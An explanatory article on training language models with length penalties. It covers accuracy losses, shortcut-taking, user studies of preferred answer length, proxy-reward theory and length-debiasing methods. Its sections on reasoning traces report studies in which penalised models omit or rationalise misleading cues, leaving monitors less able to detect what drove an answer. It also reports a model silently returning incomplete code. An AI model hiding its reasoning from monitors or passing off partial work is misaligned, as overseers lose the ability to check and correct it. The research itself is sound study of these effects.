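The outside measure must also test something different from the reward. Keyword density is a poor choice for WalkVLM-LR, and CaptionQA is a poor choice for CapRL-3B, because each is too similar to the model's reward. For a walking assistant, a person could check a few hundred reminders against the video and count how many put the obstacle on the correct side.

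## What else changes when length is penalised?

Training with a length reward changes the weights that determine all of a model's behaviour, so it can also affect the model's accuracy, the methods it uses, and how much its reasoning trace reveals about where an answer came from. Asking for brevity in a prompt does not change the weights and affects only the response to that prompt, so its effects need separate evidence.

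### Which problems lose accuracy

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, trained models to choose between listed options, such as whether a policy approves or denies a request to export data. The model first gives each option a probability. If none reaches 0.9, it writes a reasoning trace of up to 4,096 tokens and averages its new probabilities with the old ones, giving the new ones three times the weight. The reward for a trace is

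R = S(after) − S(before) − 0.0001 · max(0, ℓ − B)

S scores the probabilities against the right answer, ℓ is the trace's length, and B is a token budget. With a budget of 512 tokens, a 2,100-token trace loses 0.16 points and a 500-token trace loses none.

The main test, DecisionPivot, has 7,800 questions. Most of them come in pairs that differ in one detail, which changes the answer. The model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last three columns come from 2,986 questions like those in the training data, and the model was made to reason on every one.

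| Training | DecisionPivot pairs | Ordinary questions | Average trace | Traces finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 74.4% | 1,140 tokens | 89.5% |
| Budget of 512 | 52.9% | 74.6% | 511 | 99.7% |
| Budget of 2,048 | 59.2% | 74.3% | 677 | 99.3% |
| Budget of 3,072 | 59.9% | 74.8% | 722 | 99.3% |
| No length penalty | 61.7% | 74.5% | 1,186 | 91.6% |

The smallest budget roughly halved the length of the traces on both sets of questions. It lowered the score on DecisionPivot by 7.5 points but did not lower it on the ordinary questions, so a developer who tested only the ordinary questions would have missed the drop. The model scored highest on DecisionPivot when it had no length penalty, but its traces there were 40% longer, apparently in comparison with the budget of 3,072. About a third of them reached the 4,096-token limit unfinished, compared with a tenth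 under that budget.

Zhuang and colleagues grouped the DecisionPivot questions by the length of the model's traces before reinforcement learning to see where accuracy was lost. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions that had taken fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those that had taken between 2,048 and 4,095. Raising the budget to 3,072 reduced that loss to 4.2 points.

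Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model failed to finish its trace on 54% of the questions, often because it was repeating itself. After training with the 3,072-token budget, its accuracy on these questions rose by 7.3 points, although part of the gain may be luck, since some of those traces might have finished on a second attempt without the training. On questions where it had originally finished after 2,048 to 4,095 tokens, accuracy fell by 3.4 points. If trace length is a rough guide to difficulty, accuracy fell on problems that were hard but within the model's reach, and did not fall on easy ones.

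Arora and Zanette found nearly the reverse with their gated reward, which compares each correct answer's length with that of the other correct answers. They compared their 7-billion-parameter model trained with the strongest penalty they tried (α = 0.4) to the same model trained without a length term.

| Test | Accuracy, no length term | Accuracy, α = 0.4 | Tokens, no length term | Tokens, α = 0.4 |
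|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 93.6% | 82.3% | 1,346 | 106 |
| MATH500 | 92.7% | 83.3% | 3,340 | 1,719 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.7% | 51.3% | 11,725 | 9,832 |

Accuracy fell 11 points on the easiest test and 2.4 on the hardest, where 2.4 points is less than one problem out of 30. The design of the two rewards probably explains much of the difference. A fixed budget gives no extra reward for shortening a trace that is already within it, which protects accuracy on easy problems. A reward that compares answers within a group can keep favouring shorter ones, and on school arithmetic it did so until the model was writing about 100 tokens.

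Some of the text that training removed was clearly useless. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page that discussed Boolean algebra, Roman numerals and Euclid. After training with an α of 0.4, its trace was three sentences long, though the answer that followed still listed two steps to reach 2.

The penalty also helps by teaching models to stop. In a test on an earlier version of their model, Zhuang and colleagues replaced the score for good probabilities with random numbers and kept the length penalty. Nearly every trace still finished. For a model that often runs out of tokens before answering, finishing can outweigh the lost reasoning. The 9-billion-parameter model's average trace on ordinary questions fell from 2,494 tokens to 868 with the 3,072-token budget, and its accuracy on DecisionPivot rose from 53.3% to 59.9%.

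### Shortcuts

Accuracy scores don't show how a model saves tokens. In early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward, then tested it on other kinds of tasks and read its outputs.

In one task, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". The original model went through the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with an α of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 84%. In about half of its wrong attempts, it checked the text a paragraph at a time and found no mistakes.

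The model chose the quicker method at the start of the trace, so the penalty affected its plan as well as its wording. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it checked each word again. It evidently could still do this but no longer did so by default.

The drop is about 2.3 times its standard error, which is suggestive, but only for one text with one mistake. The researchers also compared the trained model with the original, not with one trained on the same problems without a length term, so the mathematics training itself could have contributed to the drop.

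A second task did include that comparison. The model received the code for a class (a bundle of related functions, called methods), had to move one method out into a separate function, and had to return the complete revised code. The most compressed model, trained for 100 steps with an α of 0.4 and 60 more at 0.6, attempted each problem 50 times. Its success rate dropped sharply on two problems. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the method had been, but then often stopped without returning the rest.

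The methods the model left out needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, the model continued to the end and its performance recovered fully. They conclude that the model still completes the essence of the task. A programmer would probably disagree, because pasting the result over the original file would delete working methods. A second model that read the traces could not detect the decision to leave code out.

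A judging model compared answers to 100 real requests from chat users, with and without the length term in training. It found almost no difference in invented facts, confusion, rudeness or the amount of information. A sample of 100 could easily miss a small change, but it would have revealed a large one. On 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception, however, three length-penalised models refused curtly more often and explained their refusals less often, while the share of requests they complied with hardly changed.

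### What the trace admits

People and programs read reasoning traces to check why a model gave an answer. A trace is called faithful if it reflects what the answer relied on. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons such checks may become less reliable. When every token lowers the reward, a model may learn not to disclose what it relied on if the disclosure doesn't improve the answer.

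A common test is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint presumably influenced it, and the model should mention the hint in its reasoning trace. When Anthropic ran this test with several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time.

In a later version of their paper, Arora and Zanette reported that faithfulness fell as the length penalty grew. The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B found that it rose, both in their own models and in the ones Arora and Zanette had trained, so the disagreement must come largely from how each pair measured faithfulness.

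Arora and Zanette searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention counted. The later researchers had a language model judge whether the hint appeared in the trace as a reason for the answer. A trace that includes "the professor thinks it's A, but I should work it out myself" and then ends with the answer A passes the word search but fails the stricter test.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 100 times (the numbers here are invented). Before training, 20 traces give the hint as a reason, 40 mention it but claim to set it aside, and 40 leave it out. After training, the figures are 30, 10 and 60. Mentions have fallen from 60 to 40, while traces that admit relying on the hint have risen from 20 to 30. Both groups could report their results correctly, because Arora and Zanette counted mentions and the later researchers counted admissions. A reader checking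 the traces would find more that admit relying on the hint, but also more that leave it out. When the later researchers counted mentions instead, and moved the hint because its position in the prompt changes the result considerably, they matched Arora and Zanette's figures within the margin of error for all but one model.

Shorter traces might be more faithful simply because they are short, since the original model's admission rate also varied with length. To test this, the researchers took the original Qwen3-4B's rate at each length and calculated what its average would be if its traces were as short as the trained model's. At the strongest penalty, the difference in length accounted for about 41% of the increase in the admission rate. The other 59% appeared between traces of the same length, and the researchers could not explain it.

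Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. Little (2026), in *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, also trained Qwen3-4B, along with a 14-billion-parameter version. Misleading hints influenced the answers about as much as before, but a monitor reading the traces detected that influence less often. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions mostly held up, so a developer who tracked only accuracy and token count would have considered the training successful.

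Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models with each of three methods: a hard cut-off, L1's exact target and Kimi's comparison within the group. Testing L1 at 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens brought the total to 15 cases. They separately measured two things that the hint test combines.

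The first measure is how much the trace helps an observer predict the model's behaviour in a similar case. Other language models tried to predict its answers with and without the trace. For the original Qwen3-8B, they were right 68.3% of the time without it and 77.8% with it, so the trace closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. The share of the gap closed fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. With L1 on Olmo3-7B, it fell from 38% to about 21% as the traces shrank by around 70%.

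The trained models' answers were harder to predict mostly because the models had become less consistent, not because of flaws in the traces. No explanation can help an observer predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and for 1% of the others. After training with L1 at 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal levels, though it still gave glucose as the main factor in its traces.

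Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones, so reinforcement learning on mathematics could have caused some of the inconsistency even without a length penalty. Inconsistency isn't an inevitable result of that training, though, since Kimi's method shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and made its answers easier to predict.

The second measure, monitorability, is how well a monitor that reads only the trace can detect whether something added to the prompt changed the answer. A score of 1 means the monitor catches enough of the influenced answers and raises no false alarms. When the addition revealed the user's own opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with traces up to 70% shorter. When the addition was a misleading cue in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favour option A, L1 at 512 tokens lowered the scores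 of all three models by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The traces failed in two ways. Qwen3-8B often left the cue out. Among its responses that followed the cue, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring it in the trace, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B tended to mention the cue but present it as agreeing with its own clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The share of such traces, all of which a word search would count as faithful, rose from 11% to 37%.

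This is the opposite of what the two researchers found with a very similar model and a judge that also looked for reliance on the hint. Their reward applied only to correct answers, whereas L1's target applies to all answers. One experiment also used a professor's opinion as the hint, and the other used a clinical cue. Either difference could explain the opposite results, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell. The amount of compression doesn't explain them, because the two researchers cut their model's output to about 15% of its original length.

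Some models also became easier to mislead. A false claim about what doctors most often diagnose raised the original Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the wrong answer by 25 percentage points. After training with Kimi's method, the increase was 39 points. Users' opinions didn't influence these models' answers any more than before.

### Asking for brevity

An instruction to be brief can raise accuracy on some problems. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks and identified the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then retested three small and four large models on these problems, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension.

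| Instruction | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Be brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

The large models gained 26.3 points while their typical response shrank from 197 tokens to 78. They overtook the small models on the set's mathematics and science problems. Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes because they write too much, which fits the earlier finding that verbose answers to factual questions tend to be less accurate.

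The size of the gain depends heavily on how he chose the problems. He selected them because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change to the prompt would probably have raised the scores. He did not try the instruction on the other 1,370 problems. A gain of 26.3 points on 115 problems is about 30 more correct answers, and a loss of only 2.2 points on the rest would cancel it.

Even within the selected set, brevity did not always help. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap between small and large models grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that these questions require the model to connect several sentences, which takes words. When he asked for only the answer, both small and large models became less accurate. The models he tested write their reasoning in the response, so a word limit cuts reasoning as well as padding.

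A length limit can also push a model into saying something false when the question contains a mistake. Suppose a pedestrian asks whether the light has turned green and wants only a yes or a no. If she is looking at the cyclists' light, either answer could mislead her, and the model needs a few more words to point out the mistake. Benchmarks with one correct answer per question, like Hakim's, don't test for this. Brevity could therefore raise scores on them by cutting padding that might contain errors, and still produce more false statements in conversation because the model has too little room to correct the user.

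An instruction to be brief can include an exception, for example "answer in one sentence unless the question rests on a mistake". Training with a length reward can teach the same exception only if the training data contains such questions and another part of the reward increases when the model corrects the mistake.

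## Do hand-built rewards capture what users want?

A model can keep its accuracy and use fewer tokens but still write reminders that don't help the person who hears them. Researchers need users to find this out, and few of the studies of length rewards described so far involved any. Li and colleagues did ask people about WalkVLM-LR, but they asked only seven, and may not have included anyone who would need it.

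### The volunteers' votes

Li and colleagues collected three videos: a pedestrian walkway at night, a park by day and a street by day. They took a frame every two seconds. WalkVLM-LR, the original Qwen2-VL-2B and a version of Qwen2-VL-2B with supervised fine-tuning each wrote a reminder for every frame. The seven volunteers then picked the most informative, the most accurate and the most redundant reminder for each frame.

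Volunteers clearly preferred WalkVLM-LR for informativeness and accuracy, and they gave it far fewer votes for redundancy than the other models. The untrained model also did well on both qualities, but the volunteers found it very redundant. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the redundancy somewhat but did less for informativeness and accuracy.

These votes are better evidence than keyword density because the volunteers didn't use a reward formula. But the votes only compare reminders with one another, so the most accurate of three can still be wrong. Li and colleagues also don't report how many frames the volunteers judged or how often they agreed.

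The paper does not state whether any of the volunteers was blind or had low vision. Most of them could presumably see the frames, since they had to judge whether a reminder described the scene accurately. That could bias the votes towards short reminders. Someone who reads "Bicycle ahead" next to a photograph can already see which side the bicycle is on, so they don't need to be told, but padding still annoys them. But the volunteers read the reminders at their own pace, and a walker who has to listen to a long one while moving might dislike it even more. The study can't show which effect is larger.

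Blind people had some influence on the training data. *GuideDog* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares several datasets for guiding blind pedestrians, and lists a survey as the way blind people were involved in the one that Li and colleagues used. But their wishes could affect WalkVLM-LR only through the annotations, and only two of the four rewards depend on those.

### Three failures and four rewards

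Li and colleagues also published three reminders that the model got wrong. In one, pedestrians on a busy street were at eleven, twelve (straight ahead) and one o'clock, but the model wrote, "There is a pedestrian at two o'clock direction, be cautious." It left out some of the pedestrians and gave a direction where there was no one to avoid.

On a dark road, the model mentioned a car on the left and a bicycle on the right, then advised the walker to "Continue straight to avoid any obstacles", although there were obstacles close by in the walker's path. In a cluttered scene, it wrote 35 words about some parked bicycles and the importance of keeping away from them, but omitted a pedestrian approaching from directly ahead.

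The table shows which rewards could have lowered the score of each reminder. The Simplicity scores assume an ideal length of 20 words and a maximum score of 1, as in the earlier worked example.

| Failure | Words | Simplicity | Fluency | Accuracy | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction, people left out | 10 | 0.75 | No effect | Small loss | Loss if directions are keywords |
| Nearby obstacle left out | 24 | 0.96 | No effect | Loss if the annotation names it | Loss if the annotation names it |
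| Approaching pedestrian left out, long text | 35 | 0.44 | Almost no effect | Loss if the annotation names the pedestrian | Loss if the annotation names the pedestrian |

The reminder that sends the walker towards unseen obstacles scores almost the maximum for length. None of the four formulas takes the image as input, so the reward's only information about the street comes from the annotation. If the annotator overlooked the nearby obstacle, a reminder that mentioned it would probably score lower than one that didn't. The formulas also penalize every missing keyword equally, whether it names a litter bin or a car.

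A wrong direction may lower the reward even less than the table suggests. Li and colleagues calculate keyword density by counting two words as synonyms if a text encoder rates their similarity above 0.9. Encoders often give similar ratings to words that occur in the same contexts, as "left" and "right" do. If the Keywords Reward uses the same rule and "left" and "right" score above 0.9, a reminder with the wrong direction could still receive credit for the keyword.

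The 35-word reminder is different because three of the four rewards should have counted against it. The model may have written it anyway because GRPO can reinforce only what the model sometimes writes. If none of the reminders sampled for a scene like this mentions the pedestrian, comparing them can't teach the model to include that detail.

Some of these errors probably begin in the model's vision. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, found that models confuse clock directions. Models told to use only directions from nine to three o'clock sometimes answered "8 o'clock" for an object at ten o'clock from the walker's position. The researchers suspect that the models learned to describe positions within a picture rather than from where a person stands. A better reward would do little for a model that can't locate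 the obstacle, but it could do more to improve what the model chooses to mention. Li and colleagues identify this as the other weakness, since the model describes distant, eye-catching objects and neglects the ones about to matter.

### What blind and low-vision participants asked for

Kim and colleagues, most of them at the Korean university KAIST, began their study with eight blind or low-vision people, the intended users of such systems. Seven were men and one was a woman. Three were totally blind, and most used a white cane. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

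Six of them took part in the first round, which was held in person. They listened to descriptions that various models had written, each from a photograph, in answer to requests such as "enter this shop". They rated how afraid each description would make them, whether it was actionable, sufficient and concise, and how good it was overall.

The descriptions did fairly well on fear and actionability. Participants' complaints were about how the models presented the information. They wanted a fixed structure with a brief overview before the details, concrete directions, and distances in metres or steps. They had little use for general warnings about cars or pedestrians, which GPT-4o mini often added when it revised the other models' text.

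Kim and colleagues then wrote a template with a sentence on the scene, a sentence on the main obstacles, and one to three numbered steps. In a second round, four participants, two of them new, used screen readers to compare descriptions online. They strongly preferred descriptions that followed the template. They also preferred ones that a person had corrected, although they didn't know which those were. Opinions on adding more detail were divided, as in the first round.

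The study had too few participants to establish how common each preference is. It does show that people who agreed about almost everything else, including structure and accuracy, did not agree on whether they wanted detail or brevity. WalkVLM-LR's reward has a term for length but none for structure or for giving a distance.

The recommendations in *GuideDog* support the same conclusion. The paper condenses advice from earlier user studies and from organisations that train sighted guides into three standards: describe the surroundings, give the type and position of obstacles, and finish with a short summary and a direction. It prefers steps and clock directions to exact measurements such as five metres, and warns against overwhelming the listener with detail.

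By these standards, the opening of the forty-word reminder about the bicycle has some use. Guides use sentences like "You are walking on a paved footpath in a shopping street" to orient someone in an unfamiliar place. This one helps her when she arrives in the street, but it is useless two seconds later, when the camera takes another frame. The reminder should also mention the bicycle first.

### What a single ideal length loses

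One example answer that follows Kim and colleagues' template takes about 80 words to guide the user to a shop door, past a signpost, a low kerb and a step. With an ideal length of 20, the Simplicity Reward would subtract 9 points from it, far more than all the other rewards could add within their usual range. The request differs from WalkVLM-LR's task, because someone standing still and planning a route has half a minute to listen, which someone about to walk into a bicycle does not. But the same person makes both requests, perhaps within the same minute, and a single ideal length suits at most one of them.

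The problem remains even if the assistant only gives warnings. Suppose that half of all scenes contain one obstacle and need an 8-word warning, while the other half contain several and need 32 words. A designer might reasonably choose the average, 20 words, as the ideal length. Perfect warnings of 8 and 32 words would then each lose 0.36 points. The model can recover those points by adding 12 unnecessary words to the short warning or by dropping a hazard or two from the long one, but neither change would please the walker.

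The same arithmetic applies when two people want different lengths. A walker who knows the street may want 8 words where a visitor wants 32, so training towards 20 gives neither of them the length they want.

When Kim and colleagues expanded their study to a larger set of 2,112 descriptions, they judged it impractical to recruit enough blind participants, so they used 25 sighted annotators. Because sighted people can't authentically judge how afraid a blind person would feel, the researchers replaced fear and actionability with things that can be judged from a photograph, such as whether the directions and distances are right, whether the advice is safe, and whether the description invents objects. The substitution is sensible, but it leaves the larger dataset without a direct measure of fear.

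The sighted annotators more often found the descriptions insufficient than wordy. Kim and colleagues conclude that sufficiency influenced the overall rating most. They report the correlation between the two as 0.85 in the text and 0.33 under the figure, so its size is uncertain, but sufficiency ranks first in both places.

Kim and colleagues later used these scores to test an automatic evaluator, so the test could miss any problem that both the evaluator and the annotators overlooked. *GuideDog* cites earlier work showing that sighted annotators often struggle to anticipate what blind people need. Its three annotators were also sighted, but they were asked to check descriptions against the published standards instead of judging for themselves what would help.

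### Length preferences in other settings

Most language model users can see the screen and have time to read, but the length they want still depends on the task. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026) gave 26 participants three tasks: planning a trip to Turkey, choosing a smartphone, and checking claims about a detox diet. Each participant did every task once, with a different assistant each time. All three assistants used GPT-4.1 and differed only in their instructions, which made one energetic and sociable, one neutral, and one careful and methodical. The table shows how much participants trusted each assistant and would rely on it.

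| Assistant | Average response | Travel | Shopping | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic | 146 words | 5.62 | 4.72 | 5.12 |
| Neutral | 115 words | 4.50 | 5.94 | 4.58 |
| Methodical | 90 words | 5.03 | 4.97 | 5.53 |

Participants most trusted the assistant with the longest responses for travel and the one with the shortest responses for health. For shopping, they preferred the one in between, and in their comments they asked for direct, specific recommendations. The difference between tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but only eight or nine people used each assistant for each task, and most were young and studied or worked in computing.

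The assistants also differed in more than length. In the health task, participants commented on evidence and caution, so the methodical assistant may have won because it was careful rather than brief. The study does suggest that the best style depends on the task and the person. The more extraverted a participant was relative to their conscientiousness, the more they tended to trust the energetic assistant over the methodical one.

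A response length fixed in training may be hard to change afterwards, even for an assistant that has learned what a user wants. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on preferences such as how much explanation to give, which could differ between work and private life or change over four months. Even when an assistant had the right preference available, the model's default behaviour was difficult to override. The users were simulated from television comedy characters, so the experiment is evidence only about how models behave.

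When people ask chatbots about health, what they say about the length of responses differs from what they do. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google watched people ask chatbots about their own health. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for several turns before it answered. Most read its messages in full, and all ten answered at least one of its questions.

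The eleven people in the next study used chatbots that tended to give longer responses. They were more likely to scan the text for relevant parts, yet when the researchers asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. Only one of ten answered the chatbot's questions directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as points to think about privately. Sayres and colleagues blame the long responses and the questions' inconsistent placement.

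These participants' ratings would support a longer target for a length reward, even though their reading would support a shorter one. They also couldn't see what they lost with the long answers, because a person who misses a question can't know how much better the answer would have been with the missing detail. In a later version, the researchers put the questions in one column and the current answer in another. People then answered the questions far more often, so layout had caused part of the problem that seemed to come from length.

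The clearest public protest against shorter answers followed the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025), many users felt the new model's answers were shorter and less engaging, even for simple questions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are still fuming about GPT-5’s downgrades* quotes one of the most popular complaints on Reddit, which begins "Short replies that are insufficient". Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the older GPT-4o would return for paying users (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

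The complaints don't show that brevity was the main problem. The same Reddit post also contains complaints about the model's tone, lower usage limits and the loss of other models. Fortune (2025) reports that users resented not being able to choose which model answered them, and that OpenAI had to repair the software that chose it. People who are content with short answers also rarely post about them. Still, GPT-5 was among the most concise models on YapBench's factual questions, which are scored only on conciseness, and some of its daily users saw its short answers as a loss.

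### When people prefer text that misleads them

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found a reason to be cautious about replacing formulas with a reward for whatever length people like best. They showed participants a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Most participants didn't know enough to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had to judge by the explanation.

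In the main experiment on length, 179 participants saw explanations in three lengths, each with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. The model had already chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation, so a longer explanation couldn't make the answer more accurate. Longer explanations still made participants more confident in the answer, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants' estimates became more accurate when the confidence expressed in the wording matched the probability the model assigned to the answer.

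*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and understanding, although it compares predictions made with and without explanations. Twenty-eight participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

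Readers may miss a model's errors when its explanation is too short or too long. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged a model's reasoning on critical-thinking tasks. They did well at every length when the reasoning was right, but when it was wrong, they did better with medium-length explanations than with short or long ones. A very short explanation may give the reader too little to check, and a long one may hide the faulty step, but the study found an association and did not establish the reason.

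None of WalkVLM-LR's four rewards depends on whether the model is sure of what it describes. A walker can't check its reminders against the street, so misplaced confidence could harm her more than it harms someone reading a trivia answer.

### What happens to the qualities a reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when it does harm to optimise a goal that omits some of what a person values. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and assume that the person's utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, which they express as a constraint:

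C(s) ≤ 0

C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are used up, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute k has a lowest possible value, b_k. The agent receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and it increases this utility as far as it can.

Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy further, so the state would not have been final.

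This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the lowest value might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition for serious harm. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states with U(s) ≥ u must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that no attribute can grow or shrink forever while the person stays at least that well off. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility to u or below, for any u, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this result fails.

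Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. It has four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100, and utility is the sum of the attributes. The same numbers work for a reminder whose attributes are brevity, keywords, direction and urgency, with only brevity and keywords in the reward. Suppose the untrained model starts at 2 for brevity and keywords and 6.8 for direction and urgency, for a utility of 17.6. As training shifts effort towards the rewarded pair, the reward keeps rising. The walker's utility rises only until all four attributes are at 5, where it peaks at 20, and then falls to 14.1 as brevity and keywords reach 7.1 and the other two drop to 0.

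Urgency fits the assumptions quite well. Words such as "stop" or "now" use some of the limited length and add no reward unless the annotation contains them. In the earlier worked example, putting "Careful" in front of a correct reminder lowered its total reward by 0.8. Training on these formulas therefore favors dropping such words, even when a bicycle is two steps away.

Direction fits less well, because naming the correct side takes no more words than naming the wrong one, so the length limit does not force the model to sacrifice accuracy. The rewards also do not omit direction completely. In the same example, a reminder with the sides swapped lost only 0.14 points. The theorem covers attributes that are missing from the proxy, not those to which the proxy gives far too little weight. Here the more likely result is that the model hardly gets better at naming the correct side, since training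 barely rewards it. The floor makes that dangerous, because a wrong direction sends the walker into the bicycle, while a missing one leaves her guessing.

Real training also stops long before the reward reaches its maximum. Li and colleagues trained for a single epoch, and in the example above, stopping early could leave the walker near the peak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that propose limiting how strongly a system optimises, for similar reasons. Li and colleagues did not measure directions or urgency before and after training, so we can't tell where on the curve WalkVLM-LR stopped.

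One result from image captioning does look like the predicted decline. When Ye and colleagues trained their captioning model with all its rewards except precision, it scored lower for correct and complete claims than before training.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the outcome can improve if the person periodically revises the proxy based on what the agent has done. The three failed reminders would be a good place to start. Li and colleagues instead suggest depth sensors, more varied training data and better attention to close obstacles, and leave the reward formulas unchanged.

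### The case for formulas

Learned rewards are not an obvious alternative, because they can pick up a human bias towards length that a word count does not have. If longer explanations raise people's confidence whether or not the answer is right, a reward model trained on their judgements could easily learn to reward length, as several have.

Preference data for this task is also hard to obtain. Kim and colleagues recruited eight blind or low-vision people, far too few to train a reward model. Li and colleagues' formulas need no preference judgements, although two of them need an annotation for every sample. The formulas also take little compute, which matters because GRPO scores several responses to every image.

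WalkVLM-LR scored higher than the supervised version of the same model on every automatic measure of its reminders and in the volunteers' votes. The two training runs differed in other ways, so the rewards may not account for all of the improvement, but length, fluency, keywords and similarity to an annotation are evidently related to what people look for in a reminder.

The main advantage of a formula is that people can inspect it. Anyone can work out that, under the assumed settings, a swapped direction lowers the reward by 0.14 points and the word "Careful" lowers it by 0.8. A designer who finds those penalties absurd can change them the same day, whereas finding a similar flaw in a reward model takes experiments. But people can only check the formula this way if the settings are public. Li and colleagues leave the ideal length and the weights out of their paper, so an organisation for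 blind people would have to look in the code to find out how much the system rewards a correct direction.

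## What can be used instead of a fixed length target?

A formula with one ideal length is easy to inspect, but it can't suit both a scene that needs 8 words and one that needs 32. Designers can instead remove a reward model's preference for length, train a scorer to recognise unnecessary text, give an AI judge a list of criteria, or let the user choose the length. Unlike a word count, most of these options require resources such as preference data, reference answers or a reliable judge.

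### Learning preferences without learning length

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, trains a policy directly on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It needs no separate reward model and generates no new responses during training. Park, Rafailov and colleagues found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that DPO lengthens responses far more than the data would suggest. In one set of conversations, the preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, yet models trained on these pairs wrote responses about twice as long.

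Park and colleagues subtracted α points per token from the reward and repeated DPO's derivation, which adds a length term to the training loss:

loss = −log σ(β · (log ρ_w − log ρ_l) + α · (ℓ_w − ℓ_l))

Here w marks the preferred response and l marks the rejected one. For each response, ρ is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and ℓ is its length in tokens. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

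Suppose α is 0.01. At the start of training, both log ratios are zero, so every pair would have a weight of 0.5 in the update without the length term. The length term lowers this weight to 0.38 if the preferred response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and raises it to 0.62 if the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which people chose the shorter response.

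With β unchanged, the length term shortened responses without significantly changing how often GPT-4 preferred them to the dataset's responses. Models trained with the length term had win rates nearly 20% higher on conversations and nearly 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO models that wrote equally short responses. Those ordinary models were brief only because a high β had kept them close to the starting model, so they had also learned less from the preferences. This is good evidence that penalising length directly works better than restricting every kind of change.

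This method still subtracts the same amount for every token. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead let a small network learn how a reward model's scores depend on length:

1. They train an ordinary reward model on preference pairs and leave its length bias in place.
2. They train the small network to predict the reward model's scores from length alone.
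3. They continue training the reward model on the preference pairs, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two networks take turns, eight steps at a time.

The learned curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed deduction per token can't match that shape, because a deduction large enough to correct the bias among short responses penalises long ones too heavily.

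The table shows how often the reward models agreed with people on test conversations. People preferred the longer response in 58% of the pairs.

| Reward model | All pairs | People preferred the longer response | People preferred the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
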